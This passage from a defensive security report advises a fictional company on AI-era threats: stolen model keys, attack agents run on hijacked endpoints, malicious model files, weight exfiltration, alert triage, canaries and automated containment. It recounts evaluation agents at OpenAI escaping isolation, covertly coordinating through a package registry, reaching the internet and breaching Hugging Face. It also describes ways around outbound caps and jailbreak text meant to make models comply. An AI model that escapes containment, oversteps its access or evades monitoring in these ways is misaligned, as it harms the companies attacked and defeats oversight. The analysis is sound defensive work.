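| A software architect | $25,000 |

People chose to publicise these cases, so they are weak evidence of the typical loss. The Mexican team normally paid $180 a month, so the thieves used about 38 years' worth of its normal spending in two days. The team lost about $41,000 a day, close to the theoretical worst case of $46,000 a day that Sysdig calculated for this kind of theft in 2024.

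Losses can grow this large because many AI providers set no limit on use and send the bill later. At the thieves' average rate, a hard limit of $500 would have stopped them after about 18 minutes, if Google counted usage promptly. KPMG adds that a default setting in Google Cloud can let old keys, published years ago for services such as maps, call Google's AI models, so a harmless public key can become dangerous without its owner doing anything.

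A spending limit on each AI key doesn't help if a thief can create new keys. Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes an intruder who used a leaked GitHub token to set up AI services and powerful computers in the victim's cloud account. Unit 42 warns that thieves with a developer's account can also remove billing limits and turn off alerts. Brackwater should therefore prevent accounts from changing their own spending limits.

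### Attack agents on a victim's model

Some attackers use stolen access to a model endpoint to run attack agents. The agent's tools and loop stay on the attacker's computer. At every step, the agent sends its instructions, list of tools and latest results to the endpoint, which returns the next action. The target of the attack sees the attacker's network address, and the endpoint's owner pays for the agent's use of the model.

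Zenity Labs set up decoy endpoints and caught three operators doing this in the spring of 2026. One sent a 140,000-character prompt, directed the agent at a French auction site and told it to take at least 2,000 steps. Zenity blocked the attempt. At roughly four characters per token, the prompt was about 35,000 tokens long, so resending it at every step would use about 70 million tokens, not counting any results. The AI Security Institute allowed 100 million tokens for an entire run on The Last Ones, so stolen access would save such an attacker a real expense.

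*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes someone using an open Ollama server to build an attack tool for about eight and a half hours on 12 June, and again two days later. The tool used the model to identify a target's software, match it to known flaws, and pick out credentials from stolen files. In one version, the model could only suggest an attack, and an ordinary program then checked whether it had worked. That check would have caught the kind of false claims that troubled the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign. All the targets were on private practice networks, and Clark accepts that the tool may have had a legitimate purpose, although the computing was still stolen.

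An attacker who runs agents this way could use the proceeds of one theft to carry out the next. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Symantec captured the instructions for such an agent. Its operators ordered it to find targets, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners for up to 100,000 steps without asking anyone. Some of the stolen credentials would presumably be keys to more models. Symantec's decoy did not carry out the instructions, so this case, like those of Clark and Zenity, is not evidence of a completed break-in.

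Open servers are also poorly suited to running a capable agent. According to SentinelLABS, models on them most commonly have 8 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Models this small are far less capable than the ones that beat the AI Security Institute's networks. An attacker with stolen keys to the best commercial models would have a much more dangerous agent, but the provider can refuse harmful requests and cancel the key. The operators Symantec described expected refusals and included a long passage meant to persuade the model to comply.

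### A gateway that limits the loss

Suppose Brackwater starts sending its simpler requests to an outside AI provider. Its thirty insurers each use about $20 of this service a day, so the normal bill is about $600 a day. Brackwater gives each insurer its own key and sets the gateway to cut off any key that spends more than $60 in a day. It also sets a $900 daily limit at the provider.

| What the thief has | Limits that apply | Most the thief can spend in a day |
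|---|---|---|
| One insurer's key | Gateway and provider | $60 |
| All thirty insurers' keys | Gateway and provider | $900 |
| The provider key | Provider only | $900 |
| The provider key, with no limit set at the provider | None | As much as the provider will serve |

A thief with the provider key can call the provider directly, so a budget set only in the gateway doesn't limit the thief's usage. If the provider allows it, Brackwater should also restrict the key to the gateway's network address, so that the thief would have to go through the gateway to use it.

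The drawback of a low limit is that once a thief has used up the $900, all thirty insurers lose the service until the next day. An attacker might do this on purpose. The separate budgets make it harder, because on a normal day the attacker would need at least eight insurers' keys. Eight stolen keys could use up $480, and the other 22 insurers' usual spending of $440 would bring the total to $920, which is over the limit.

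The gateway should limit tokens as well as requests. At 35,000 tokens per request, a limit of 20 requests a minute would still allow about a billion tokens a day. The gateway needs only a hash of each insurer's key to check it, so it shouldn't store the keys in readable form. Brackwater should also keep as few prompts as possible and delete old logs, because the insurers' documents contain people's medical and financial details.

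Unit 42 recommends sending all AI traffic through one gateway, where a company can watch it and tie it to known machine identities. The advice is sensible, though Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells such a gateway. But a single gateway holds the keys to every AI service behind it, and the Wiz findings and the attacks on LiteLLM's packages show the risk. Brackwater can reduce that risk by putting the gateway's management pages on a separate private network and turning off features it doesn't use, including custom code.

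### Why opening data can run code

Machine-learning programs often execute part of the dataset or model they load. Pickle, a common Python format for saving objects, is the best-known example. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding an object, and a step can call almost any function on the machine. Opening a stranger's pickle file is therefore much like running the stranger's program. Many model files, especially older ones, use this format.

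Models and datasets can also include code more openly, as scripts. If the standard software doesn't support a new kind of model, its author may publish a script that defines it. Some datasets come with a loader script for the same reason. Settings can also run as code if the program evaluates templates in them, as happened on Hugging Face's workers in July 2026. Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) advises companies to treat downloaded models, datasets and loader scripts as untrusted code.

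Scanners can miss malicious model files. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face with malicious pickle code that the site's scanner had missed. The files were slightly broken, which prevented the scanner from detecting the code. But Python runs a pickle file's instructions in order, so the malicious ones at the start ran before loading failed.

### What safer file formats do and don't prevent

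Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed, is easier to trust than a pickle file limited to permitted instructions, because it contains only a short description of the weights and the numbers themselves. It can't call functions, so opening a safetensors file can't run code unless the program reading it has a flaw. PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build models, has by default accepted only a limited set of pickle instructions since version 2.6, released in January 2025. Its developers later disclosed that a flaw in earlier versions had let files run code even in this restricted mode.

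A program that reads a data-only format can still be unsafe. Ollama's memory flaw was in its loader for GGUF, a format that stores weights and settings as plain data. A crafted file made the loader read past the end of the memory it was meant to use, and anyone could send such a file to an open server.

A safe weights file may also arrive in the same folder as an unsafe script. Brackwater would need to refuse the script as well, which rules out some unusual models. No file format can show whether someone has trained a model to misbehave, for example by approving every claim that contains a certain phrase. The weights would still be valid numbers, so the loader would accept them.

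### Workers that hold nothing worth stealing

Brackwater can't be sure of finding every flaw in its file converters, so it should plan for a hostile dataset to take over the worker that opens it. The dispatcher described earlier gives each worker a token for a single dataset. A safer dispatcher would give the worker no token. It would copy the uploaded file into a new micro virtual machine without a network connection, wait for the converted file, and delete the machine.

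An intruder in that machine would find only their own dataset. They could still try to escape from the virtual machine, or produce a converted file that attacks whatever opens it next. Brackwater should therefore have its workers output a very simple format, such as plain text in fixed columns, and reject any output that doesn't match it exactly.

This isolation adds little computer time for a company of Brackwater's size. If each machine took ten seconds to start, all 900 datasets uploaded so far would have added two and a half hours. It is less suited to jobs that download extra files as they run, because someone would need to collect those files beforehand.

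Isolation also makes odd behaviour easier to spot, because a converter with no network access and no secrets has no legitimate reason to look for environment variables, secrets stores or the cloud's metadata service. Rapid7 suggests watching for data-processing jobs that read any of these.

### How long it takes to copy the weights

Attackers have stolen AI models. Morris, summarising a report by Google's threat intelligence group, mentions a healthcare organisation that had its own model and drug research stolen, and an AI media company whose attackers took internal AI material for extortion.

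Large model weights take time to copy out of a network, and a company can slow a thief down by capping outbound traffic. One terabyte takes about 2.2 hours to transfer at one gigabit per second and about nine days at 10 megabits per second. The times in the table are for a thief who can use the whole connection without interruption.

| Outbound speed | 1 terabyte | 250 gigabytes | 60 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
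| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours | 80 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days | 13 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 5.6 days |

If Brackwater's weights take up 60 gigabytes, a thief limited by a cap of 10 megabits per second could copy them in about half a day, easily within a weekend. Brackwater can set a much lower cap because its endpoint sends out only text. Even if the model produced 5,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, the endpoint would send only 0.16 megabits per second. A cap of one megabit per second leaves plenty of room for that traffic and makes the theft take most of a week. A model that produces video needs far more outbound capacity, so a cap protects it less.

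The cap gains time and nothing else. If nobody looks at the traffic for a week, the thief still gets the whole file.

### Ways around an outbound cap

Compression is the easiest. Weights often use 16 bits per number, and a thief can round them to 4 bits before sending them. This shrinks one terabyte to about 250 gigabytes and cuts the nine days to a little over two. The rounded model is somewhat worse but still useful. SentinelLABS found that 4-bit formats made up 72% of the formats on open Ollama servers, so many people find them good enough.

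A thief can also use several connections at once. With four connections, each capped at 10 megabits per second, copying the compressed file would take about 14 hours. The company has to cap the combined speed of all connections, and preferably the amount of data sent each month as well, because a patient thief could stay under any speed limit.

At Brackwater, the thief might not need the endpoint's connection. The weights are in cloud storage, and the endpoint has a key to them. If that key works from anywhere, the thief can download the file directly from the storage service at full speed, or copy it to another account with the same cloud provider. The cap does little to prevent theft until Brackwater restricts the key to its own private network.

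An insider may be able to carry the weights out on a disk or approve an exception to the cap on outbound data. Requiring two people to approve any copy of the weights addresses both problems better than a slower connection would.

Finally, an attacker can copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, someone sends a model many questions and trains another model on its answers. Google Cloud calls unauthorised distillation a form of intellectual property theft. Morris reports that some campaigns against Google's models exceeded 100 million prompts and used thousands of accounts. If 5,000 accounts shared that many prompts, each would send 20,000, as a busy customer might. The answers leave by the same route as those sent to customers, so an outbound cap strict enough to stop distillation would also prevent the company from serving its customers. Limits on each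 account make distillation slower and more expensive, but an attacker can open more accounts.

### Security levels since 2024

In 2024, the American research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which proposed five levels of security. The first should stop amateurs, the third organised criminals and insiders, and the fifth the most important operations of the most capable states. RAND also advised companies to keep weights on a few tightly controlled systems.

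The levels are still useful terms, but RAND defined them before attack agents were any good. It described the attacker at the second level as one skilled professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. At the median cost of $168 per successful attack on the AI Security Institute's hardest network, $10,000 would now pay for nearly 60. A company that planned for the second level in 2024 should probably expect much more capable attackers today.

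Google DeepMind built RAND's levels into its Frontier Safety Framework, which recommends stronger security for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard included more than 100 controls, including two-person approval and caps on outbound traffic from the systems that hold weights. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to state which attackers they are defending against. These must include insiders and non-state outside groups, which is roughly RAND's third level.

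### Confidential computing

Encryption can protect weights in storage and on the network, but the server normally has to decrypt them in memory to run the model, and an intruder who controls the machine can then read them. Confidential computing uses special hardware to encrypt that memory so that nothing outside a protected area, including the machine's own operating system, can read it. The hardware can also sign a statement of which software is running inside that area, which is called attestation.

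Brackwater could encrypt its weights and keep the decryption key in a separate service. The service would release the key only to hardware whose statement matched the approved inference server. An intruder who broke out of a pod and took over the node would then find only encrypted weights.

The protection doesn't cover flaws in the approved server itself. A bug like the one in Ollama would leak memory from inside the protected area, where the weights and customers' prompts are readable. The hardware also has weaknesses. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys from protected areas on recent Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machine. Brackwater rents its machines, so the attacker would have to be someone inside the cloud provider's data centre.

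## Detection and response against a fast attacker

A cap on outbound traffic gives Brackwater a few extra days, which help only if someone notices the theft and stops it in that time. In the summer of 2026, monitoring tools at OpenAI and Hugging Face produced warnings while OpenAI's agents were still at work. One of OpenAI's alerts came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. Much of the delay at both companies came after the warnings, because people misjudged an alert or didn't see it soon enough.

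### The attacker's clock and the defender's

Attack agents are sometimes slow to make their first move. The intruder of May 2026 took about an hour to get from the notebook server to the victim's cloud account. At Hugging Face, the agents took nearly four hours to get from their first command on a worker to an internal database. Later steps often took only minutes, so a defender has the most time at the start, when there is the least evidence.

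| Whose time | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | First cloud request to last database session, May 2026 | Under 6 minutes |
| Attacker | First command on a Hugging Face worker to database login | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| Defender | OpenAI's alert of 19 July to the start of its shutdown | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Defender | First secret leaked at Hugging Face to the last agent action | 58 hours |
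| Defender | Theft of OpenAI's registry signing key to the alert of 19 July | 6 days |

The second row combines a time from OpenAI with one from Hugging Face, and their timelines don't fully agree.

The May theft ended almost 69 minutes after the break-in, so a company that acted on the break-in within an hour would have saved its database. Zerohunt argues that the theft was over before any reasonable monitoring rule could have processed the first alert, but that is true only of the last six minutes.

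*I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (Lorica, 2026) cites an intrusion that Unit 42 investigated, in which AI helped do roughly two weeks of human work in less than ten hours. If two weeks means ten eight-hour days, the attacker worked at least eight times as fast as people would have, and saved the rest of the time by not stopping for nights and weekends.

Faster detection alone doesn't close the gap. Datadog's alert in February came within seconds, but its fix took about 11 hours.

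### Three alerts at OpenAI

Around 26 May, before any of the three alerts, an internal OpenAI team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access by an agent, according to the company.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged port scanning (checking which services the machines on a network offer). Responders correctly traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using the registry as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

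Detection had worked, and the responders had most of the facts, but they misjudged them. They seem to have considered the matter settled once they traced the scan to the company's own test. That ruled out an outside intruder, but the test was still doing things it was not supposed to do. They also apparently missed that agents had become administrators of the registry the day before.

OpenAI found that out on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the registry. Horatau points out that the outage, not the June alert, led to the real investigation. This time the responders recognised a serious compromise and took the registry offline the same day. But the incident response leaders still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. The company resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

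Detection failed between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI's timeline lists no alert in that period, although agents reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face and stole the registry's signing key.

The alert that led responders to end the activity came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a tool detected unusual identity-related requests from the registry's accounts. Responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, took over a machine in the cluster and created a new administrator account. OpenAI doesn't explain the delay, though the alert arrived at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco.

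OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff paged about a severe alert from its new monitors are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 19 July, the rule would have stopped the agents at about 12:33, more than two hours before they read the secrets. It might not have helped on 27 June, because responders who thought they had a harmless explanation could have called the alert false.

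It is harder to assess whether staff had the authority to act, because the on-call staff in June didn't ask to stop the evaluation and so were not refused. But OpenAI now plans to specify who may pause an activity, isolate systems and approve their return, which suggests that this had been unclear. In July, OpenAI could stop the attack by switching off its own test, an unusual advantage that Brackwater wouldn't have against a stranger's agent.

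### The alert that did not wake Hugging Face

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face credited AI with detecting the intrusion. A language model sorted through the company's security data, and the links between several signals revealed the compromise.

Other accounts describe problems with the alerts. noze, summarising Hugging Face's later timeline, reports that several tools produced signals, but the company didn't combine them during the attack and rated the alerts' severity too low. knightmare (2026), in *17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？* (roughly, "Why didn't 17,000 actions wake the on-call engineer?"), writes that the tools did link some of the signals, but the alert never properly reached the on-call staff. Evron, who hosted a briefing by the company's responders, also reports in *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team* that alerts had the wrong severity.

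These accounts are consistent if the software linked enough signals to reveal the attack but rated its severity too low to trigger an urgent response. Hugging Face's fix supports this reading, since a high-severity signal now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had entered on a Saturday, and the company cut them off on Monday. So detection mostly worked, but the severity rating failed. Nothing suggests that responders lacked the authority to act once they understood the alert.

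Vectra AI's *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* presents correlation as the most transferable lesson of the case. Correlating signals is valuable, but even a correct result does little good if it waits in a queue over the weekend.

OpenAI's three alerts also came on weekends. That may be chance, but a company that responds to alerts only on weekdays leaves weekend attacks unanswered until Monday, even if it monitors its systems every day.

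### Millions of events and a few real ones

Companies rate alerts by severity because monitoring produces far more of them than people can read. Suppose Brackwater's systems record 5 million events a day, and its detector flags one in every 10,000 harmless events. That produces about 500 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take almost 42 hours, which is full-time work for five of the company's forty people.

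Suppose an intruder spends one day inside and causes 30 events, half of which the detector flags. On that day, 15 of the 515 alarms are real, or about 3%. Over a year with one such day, about one alarm in 12,000 is real. Staff who have dismissed thousands of false alarms will probably dismiss the real ones too.

Brackwater can do much better by grouping events. Suppose it has 500 credentials and examines each one's activity hour by hour, which gives 12,000 credential-hours a day. It watches for three signals, namely use from a new place, a burst of permission checks, and a request for a new token. Each signal appears by chance in 1% of harmless credential-hours and in 70% of those in which an intruder is using the credential. If the signals are independent, the results are:

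| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms a day | Chance of catching the intruder in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three signals | 356 | 97% |
| One particular signal | 120 | 70% |
| Any two of the three | 3.6 | 78% |
| All three | 0.012, or one in 83 days | 34% |

The two-signal rule catches more intrusions than any single signal, with about a thirtieth of the false alarms. One engineer could check four alarms a day carefully. The rule should raise an alarm as soon as the second signal arrives, because a fast intruder may be gone by the end of the hour.

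Real signals are not independent. For example, when Brackwater deploys a new version, a program may start on a new machine, check its permissions and request a token within a minute. Twenty such cases a day would produce more than five times the number of false alarms in the table. Brackwater could ignore activity that matches a planned deployment, but an intruder who had taken over the deployment tool could then use one to avoid detection.

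Grouping by credential also works poorly against an intruder who keeps changing credentials. Defenders need to log which program obtained each new token or secret, so that they can recognize a chain of five credentials as one intrusion. knightmare recommends putting the same task identifier in the logs for programs, network traffic and credential use. Brackwater could give each uploaded dataset a job number and record that number in all three logs, without copying any secrets into them.

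A language model can help judge the remaining alarms, but using one to read every event would be expensive. At 200 tokens per event, Brackwater's 5 million events would come to a billion tokens a day. Evron notes that speed is also a limitation, and passes on a suggestion from the briefing to use classifiers, which are generally smaller and faster, for the first sorting.

### Which signals to link

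Use of one credential from many places is still a strong sign of an attack, because agents that divide up an attack tend to share what they find. At Hugging Face, the agents made 181 enrolments with the same network key. The sign is much weaker for a credential that Brackwater's own programs share, since legitimate use will also come from many places. This is another reason to give each program its own credential.

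Permission checks from a data-processing worker deserve attention because it should have no reason to make them. A run of refusals, like the 84 at Hugging Face, is even more informative, because a program that does the same job every day should almost never request access it doesn't have.

Workloads' requests for new tokens are also worth monitoring. Brackwater can list the few programs that need to obtain tokens for other accounts and raise an alarm when any other program does so. The alert that finally worked at OpenAI was broadly similar, as it concerned identity requests from a package registry's accounts.

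Detecting a forged token requires a different check, because the intruder creates it without going through the identity provider. Brackwater could compare the tokens its services accept with those its identity provider has issued. If a service accepted a token that the provider has no record of issuing, either the token is forged or the logs are faulty, and both problems need attention.

Lists of known bad addresses are much less useful when an attacker uses each address only once. The agents at Hugging Face used more than a hundred single-use addresses on one public service alone, according to noze.

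The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists signs of an AI attacker, including parallel work, repeated actions, invented details in logs, and routes that no human would take. These signs are better evidence that an agent is present than that it is hostile. Evron warns that customers' legitimate agents can look much the same, so the signs will probably cause more false alarms as more companies use agents.

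Elastic states that its existing detection rules cover the behaviour seen at Hugging Face. That may well be right, since the attack relied so heavily on stolen credentials. But Hugging Face's tools also produced alerts, so the right rules alone are not enough.

### What canary credentials add

A canary credential largely avoids the base-rate problem because no legitimate program needs it. Brackwater could put a fake storage key in each worker's environment and a few fake passwords in its secrets store. Apart from the occasional curious engineer or security scanner, anyone who tries to use one has been searching for credentials without authorization. Brackwater can therefore safely give these alerts the highest severity, which Hugging Face's alerts lacked.

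Canaries seem well suited to detecting attack agents, which test credentials to learn what they open. Suppose Hugging Face had added five canaries to the secret object that held 136 keys, and an agent had tried ten of the 141 at random. It would have had about a 31% chance of trying at least one canary, or about 76% if there had been 20 canaries. An agent that tested every key would certainly have set off the alarm.

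Agents don't choose keys at random, though, so a canary's name matters. The agents at Hugging Face started with the network key, and a canary that looked like a second network key would have been more likely to attract them than one labelled as an old test password. The alarm also goes off only if someone uses the canary, so an agent that copies all the keys but uses only the one it needs won't trigger it.

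SANS, a security training organisation, published a summary of the incident by someone who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem. The writer claims that agents cannot easily tell real credentials or systems from decoys, and recommends using decoys liberally. Attendees at Evron's briefing also thought decoys would have helped. Neither account reports a test of this. Decoy AI endpoints run by Zenity Labs and Symantec attracted people running attack agents, which offers some support, but those people were looking for free computing and had little reason to be suspicious.

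An attacker could instruct an agent to avoid any credential that looks unused. The agent would then have to investigate each credential before trying it, which would slow it down, though not by much if it worked in parallel. It might also reject some real credentials. Canary credentials take so little effort to set up that they are worthwhile anyway, and OpenAI is adding similar tripwires to its research systems.

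### Which responses to automate

No on-call engineer can reliably stop a theft that takes six minutes. Brackwater therefore needs some automatic containment, which acts without waiting for a person. The best actions to automate are easy to reverse and do little harm when the alarm is false.

| Automatic action | Cost of a false alarm | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend one worker and save its memory | One dataset arrives late | Resume the worker |
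| Cut one program's outbound connections | That program's work stops | Restore the connections |
| Freeze publishing and deployment | New versions and fixes wait | Lift the freeze |
| Disable one engineer's account | That engineer can't work or respond | Enable the account |
| Disconnect the cluster | Thirty insurers lose the service | Reconnect and clear the backlog |
| Replace the signing key | People and programs have to log in again | None |

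Brackwater could automate the first two actions on fairly weak evidence, and the third for an hour or so. It should not automatically delete a suspicious machine, because that would destroy evidence.

The right threshold depends on the number of false alarms, which is about 1,300 a year under the two-signal rule. If Brackwater has one real intrusion a year and the rule catches it, an automatic response has to prevent damage worth at least 1,300 times the cost of a false stop. Suspending a worker might cost $20 in delays and staff time, so automatic suspension would pay for itself if it prevented $26,000 of damage a year. The theft of 900 insurance datasets would surely cost more than that.

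Disconnecting the cluster might cost $2,000 each time, so it would have to prevent $2.6 million of damage to break even. It would also take the company offline for almost two hours a day if each false alarm took half an hour to clear. If a canary triggered the response instead, with two false alarms a year, disconnecting the cluster would need to prevent only $4,000 of damage.

A timer can give staff a chance to decide before an automatic system acts. OpenAI is working on a system that ends an evaluation if paged staff don't respond within a short time. Brackwater could suspend the suspicious worker at once, page an engineer, and disconnect the cluster after ten minutes if nobody has answered and the evidence is strong. The engineer also needs advance permission to disconnect it sooner. SANS reports that the post-mortem recommends authorising shutdowns in advance for a company's own agents,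 and the same reasoning applies here.

### How an attacker could provoke an outage

Anyone who learns what triggers an automatic response can trigger it on purpose. If Brackwater stopped all its workers whenever a dataset looked hostile, an extortionist could stop the work of all thirty insurers with one bad upload, without breaking in. A rule that disabled engineers' accounts after failed logins could be just as harmful, because an intruder could use it to lock out the people responding to the attack.

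The response should therefore affect only what the suspicious activity has touched. After a hostile upload, it should suspend the worker that handled the file and perhaps block further uploads from that insurer. Someone who had stolen one insurer's key could then interrupt only that insurer's uploads. Brackwater should also keep two emergency accounts that automatic rules can't disable, protect them with hardware keys, and raise an alarm whenever someone uses them.

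A limit on automatic actions is another safeguard. For example, after five suspensions in an hour, the system could keep those five workers suspended and page a person before suspending more. An attacker might use up the limit with harmless-looking nuisances before starting the real attack, so reaching the limit has to count as an emergency in itself.

The containment system also needs protection because it can disconnect everything else. Intruders can reach security tools, as the theft of OpenAI's sensor credentials showed. Brackwater should keep its containment credentials outside the cluster and let the system restrict access but never grant it. An intruder who took over the system could then use it to cause an outage but not to get further in.

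### Investigating with AI

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions. The agents reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Evron reports that the response would have taken weeks without coding agents, but that estimate probably covers more than the log analysis.

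The AI also helped Hugging Face decode data that the intruders had split up, scrambled and compressed. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets that the company recovered after decoding. A responder who relied on that search could have left the other three quarters of the exposed credentials in use.

Hugging Face first tried to do this work with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, and reports that their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. Because it ran the model on its own machines, the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in it never left the company.

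The refusals are understandable, since the same text could come from a responder or an intruder. Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. Providers can respond better to legitimate requests if they know who is asking. OpenAI, for example, offers its more permissive GPT-6.2 Astra to approved security users, but this helps only companies that have approval before they need it. SANS advises having a tested model as the fallback rather than relying on an exception process.

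Evron goes further, arguing that no company can build a defence programme without open-weight models. That claim is too strong for a company with approved access to a commercial model, although using that model would still send stolen credentials to an outside provider. Brackwater should test a local model on old logs as a precaution, and plan to run it on hardware outside the cluster, since an intruder might control the cluster's own graphics processors. Evron also advises budgeting for the computing, and estimates that the attacking side's computing cost $100,000 in this case.

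AI can also make mistakes that matter in an investigation. SANS describes logs full of agents' monologues and benchmark code that resembled rootkits (programs that hide an intruder). Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images because it couldn't tell the code from real rootkits. A model reading such logs may repeat an agent's false claim to have taken over a system. Brackwater should check each important claim against the records of the system it concerns, and give the analysis model no credentials or network access, in case the attacker has left instructions for it in the logs.

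## Which security rules of thumb fail and which still hold

No security team can fix everything, so most rely on rules of thumb about what can wait. Many of these rules assume that a human attacker will get bored, find an easier victim or lack the skill. Attack agents make those assumptions much less reliable. Rules that limit what an intruder can reach have held up better.

### "Low-severity flaws can wait"

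In 2025, the public catalogue of software flaws gained more than 40,000 entries, while the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used grew by about 400, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. With roughly one exploited flaw for every hundred new ones, postponing most repairs was a reasonable risk as long as experts were scarce and had time to attack only the most promising flaws.

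In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview the patches for 21 flaws in the core of Windows. Microsoft had rated attacks on 14 of them as less likely or unlikely. The model crashed the system using 13 of those 14, and it took full control using one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely". A crash gives an intruder no access. All 21 flaws help only someone who can already run programs on the machine, but an agent that has taken over Brackwater's data-processing worker can do that.

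Ratings also treat each flaw separately, while attackers can combine them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a Linux flaw that reveals one byte of memory at a time. Claude Mythos Preview combined it with a second flaw and gained full control of the machine in under a day for less than $2,000. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say this ability to build complete attack chains worried them most.

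CISA (2026) still tells US federal agencies to defer lower-risk flaws, which is sensible because nobody can fix 40,000 at once. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, lists the four criteria for judging risk: public exposure, known exploitation, how easily an attacker can automate the attack, and technical impact. Brackwater should treat its worker as if it faced the internet, because the worker opens outsiders' files. Under these criteria it might not count as publicly exposed, since no outsider connects to it directly.

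### "Patches can take weeks"

A bad update can stop a business, so careful companies test updates before installing them. They had time to do this because an attacker had to compare the old and new software by hand to find what the patch had fixed. The WannaCry worm of 2017 appeared 59 days after Microsoft's patch. In a 2020 Mandiant analysis cited by Xiao and colleagues, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

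Starting from 18 patches for part of the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview built its first working exploit in under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. Mozilla publishes the source code of its fixes before it releases them to users. The median gap for these patches was 19 days, so an attacker could have had an exploit weeks before anyone could install the fix. On Windows, where the model had no source code, it built eight full-takeover exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices.

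These times cover only one step of an attack, though that step used to be the slowest. The Firefox component ran on its own, without the browser's sandbox, and a real attacker would still have to find victims and deliver the exploit.

Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) recommends patching internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available. Brackwater should count the 24 hours from the patch's release, because an attacker who builds an exploit in an hour has no reason to announce it, and counting from when the exploit is known may be too late. Only ordinary package updates can still wait a week.

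### "Obscure systems are safe"

An unusual port, an undocumented internal tool or a closed-source program used to offer some protection because an attacker had to learn how it worked, which was worthwhile only if many victims used the same thing. An agent can now learn one company's unusual system for a few dollars.

The Windows results show that closed source no longer stops the best models from building exploits, though it may still slow weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.8 built two exploits for Firefox, which is open-source, and none for Windows. This comparison is rough because the two targets also differ in other ways.

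The opposite rule, that popular and heavily inspected software must be safe, is also unreliable. Carlini and colleagues found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers had been testing with automatically generated files for years.

Anthropic suggests that companies look up their own addresses in public indexes of internet scans. Brackwater might find a forgotten test server there, and switching it off would be safer than relying on it to stay unnoticed.

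### "No direct internet access means isolated"

This rule assumes that an intruder needs a direct outside connection and won't spend days looking for an indirect route. OpenAI's agents found one through the package registry and later found others. In one case, according to OpenAI, an agent got a public screenshot service to load a page that requested data from Hugging Face, then read the data from the screenshot.

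SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives another example. The security company Check Point found that ChatGPT's code sandbox blocked web requests but allowed the DNS lookups that turn website names into addresses. An attacker could use those lookups to send commands in and get results out. OpenAI fixed the flaw in February 2026, and there was no sign that anyone had abused it.

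*Agentic containment escapes* (Kennedy, 2026) describes exercises at Anthropic and Meta in which a configuration error gave models internet access, letting them act against the real systems of unrelated companies.

A better test of isolation is to list what a machine can contact, then what each of those systems can contact. OpenAI now bars its high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through other systems, except for a cached service for workflows that need it.

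### "Attackers give up and choose easier targets"

A burglar who meets a good lock may try the house next door. Relying on this works if the burglar has limited time and doesn't care which house to rob.

OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and another model might stop sooner, but a simple loop could restart it.

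The old rule still helps somewhat against mass theft, because a criminal looking for free AI computing will take the thousands of open servers first. But the criminal can also leave an agent attacking Brackwater for $11 an hour, and so has less need to choose between targets. The rule does not protect a company that holds something the attacker specifically wants, or is thought to hold it, as Hugging Face was.

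### "Known-bad addresses and file signatures identify intruders"

Attackers once reused their servers and malware because both were expensive to make, so evidence from one victim helped protect the next. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from short-lived sandboxes, according to the company's account as quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, so they had little reason to reuse anything. An intruder who logs in with a stolen key may also leave no malicious file.

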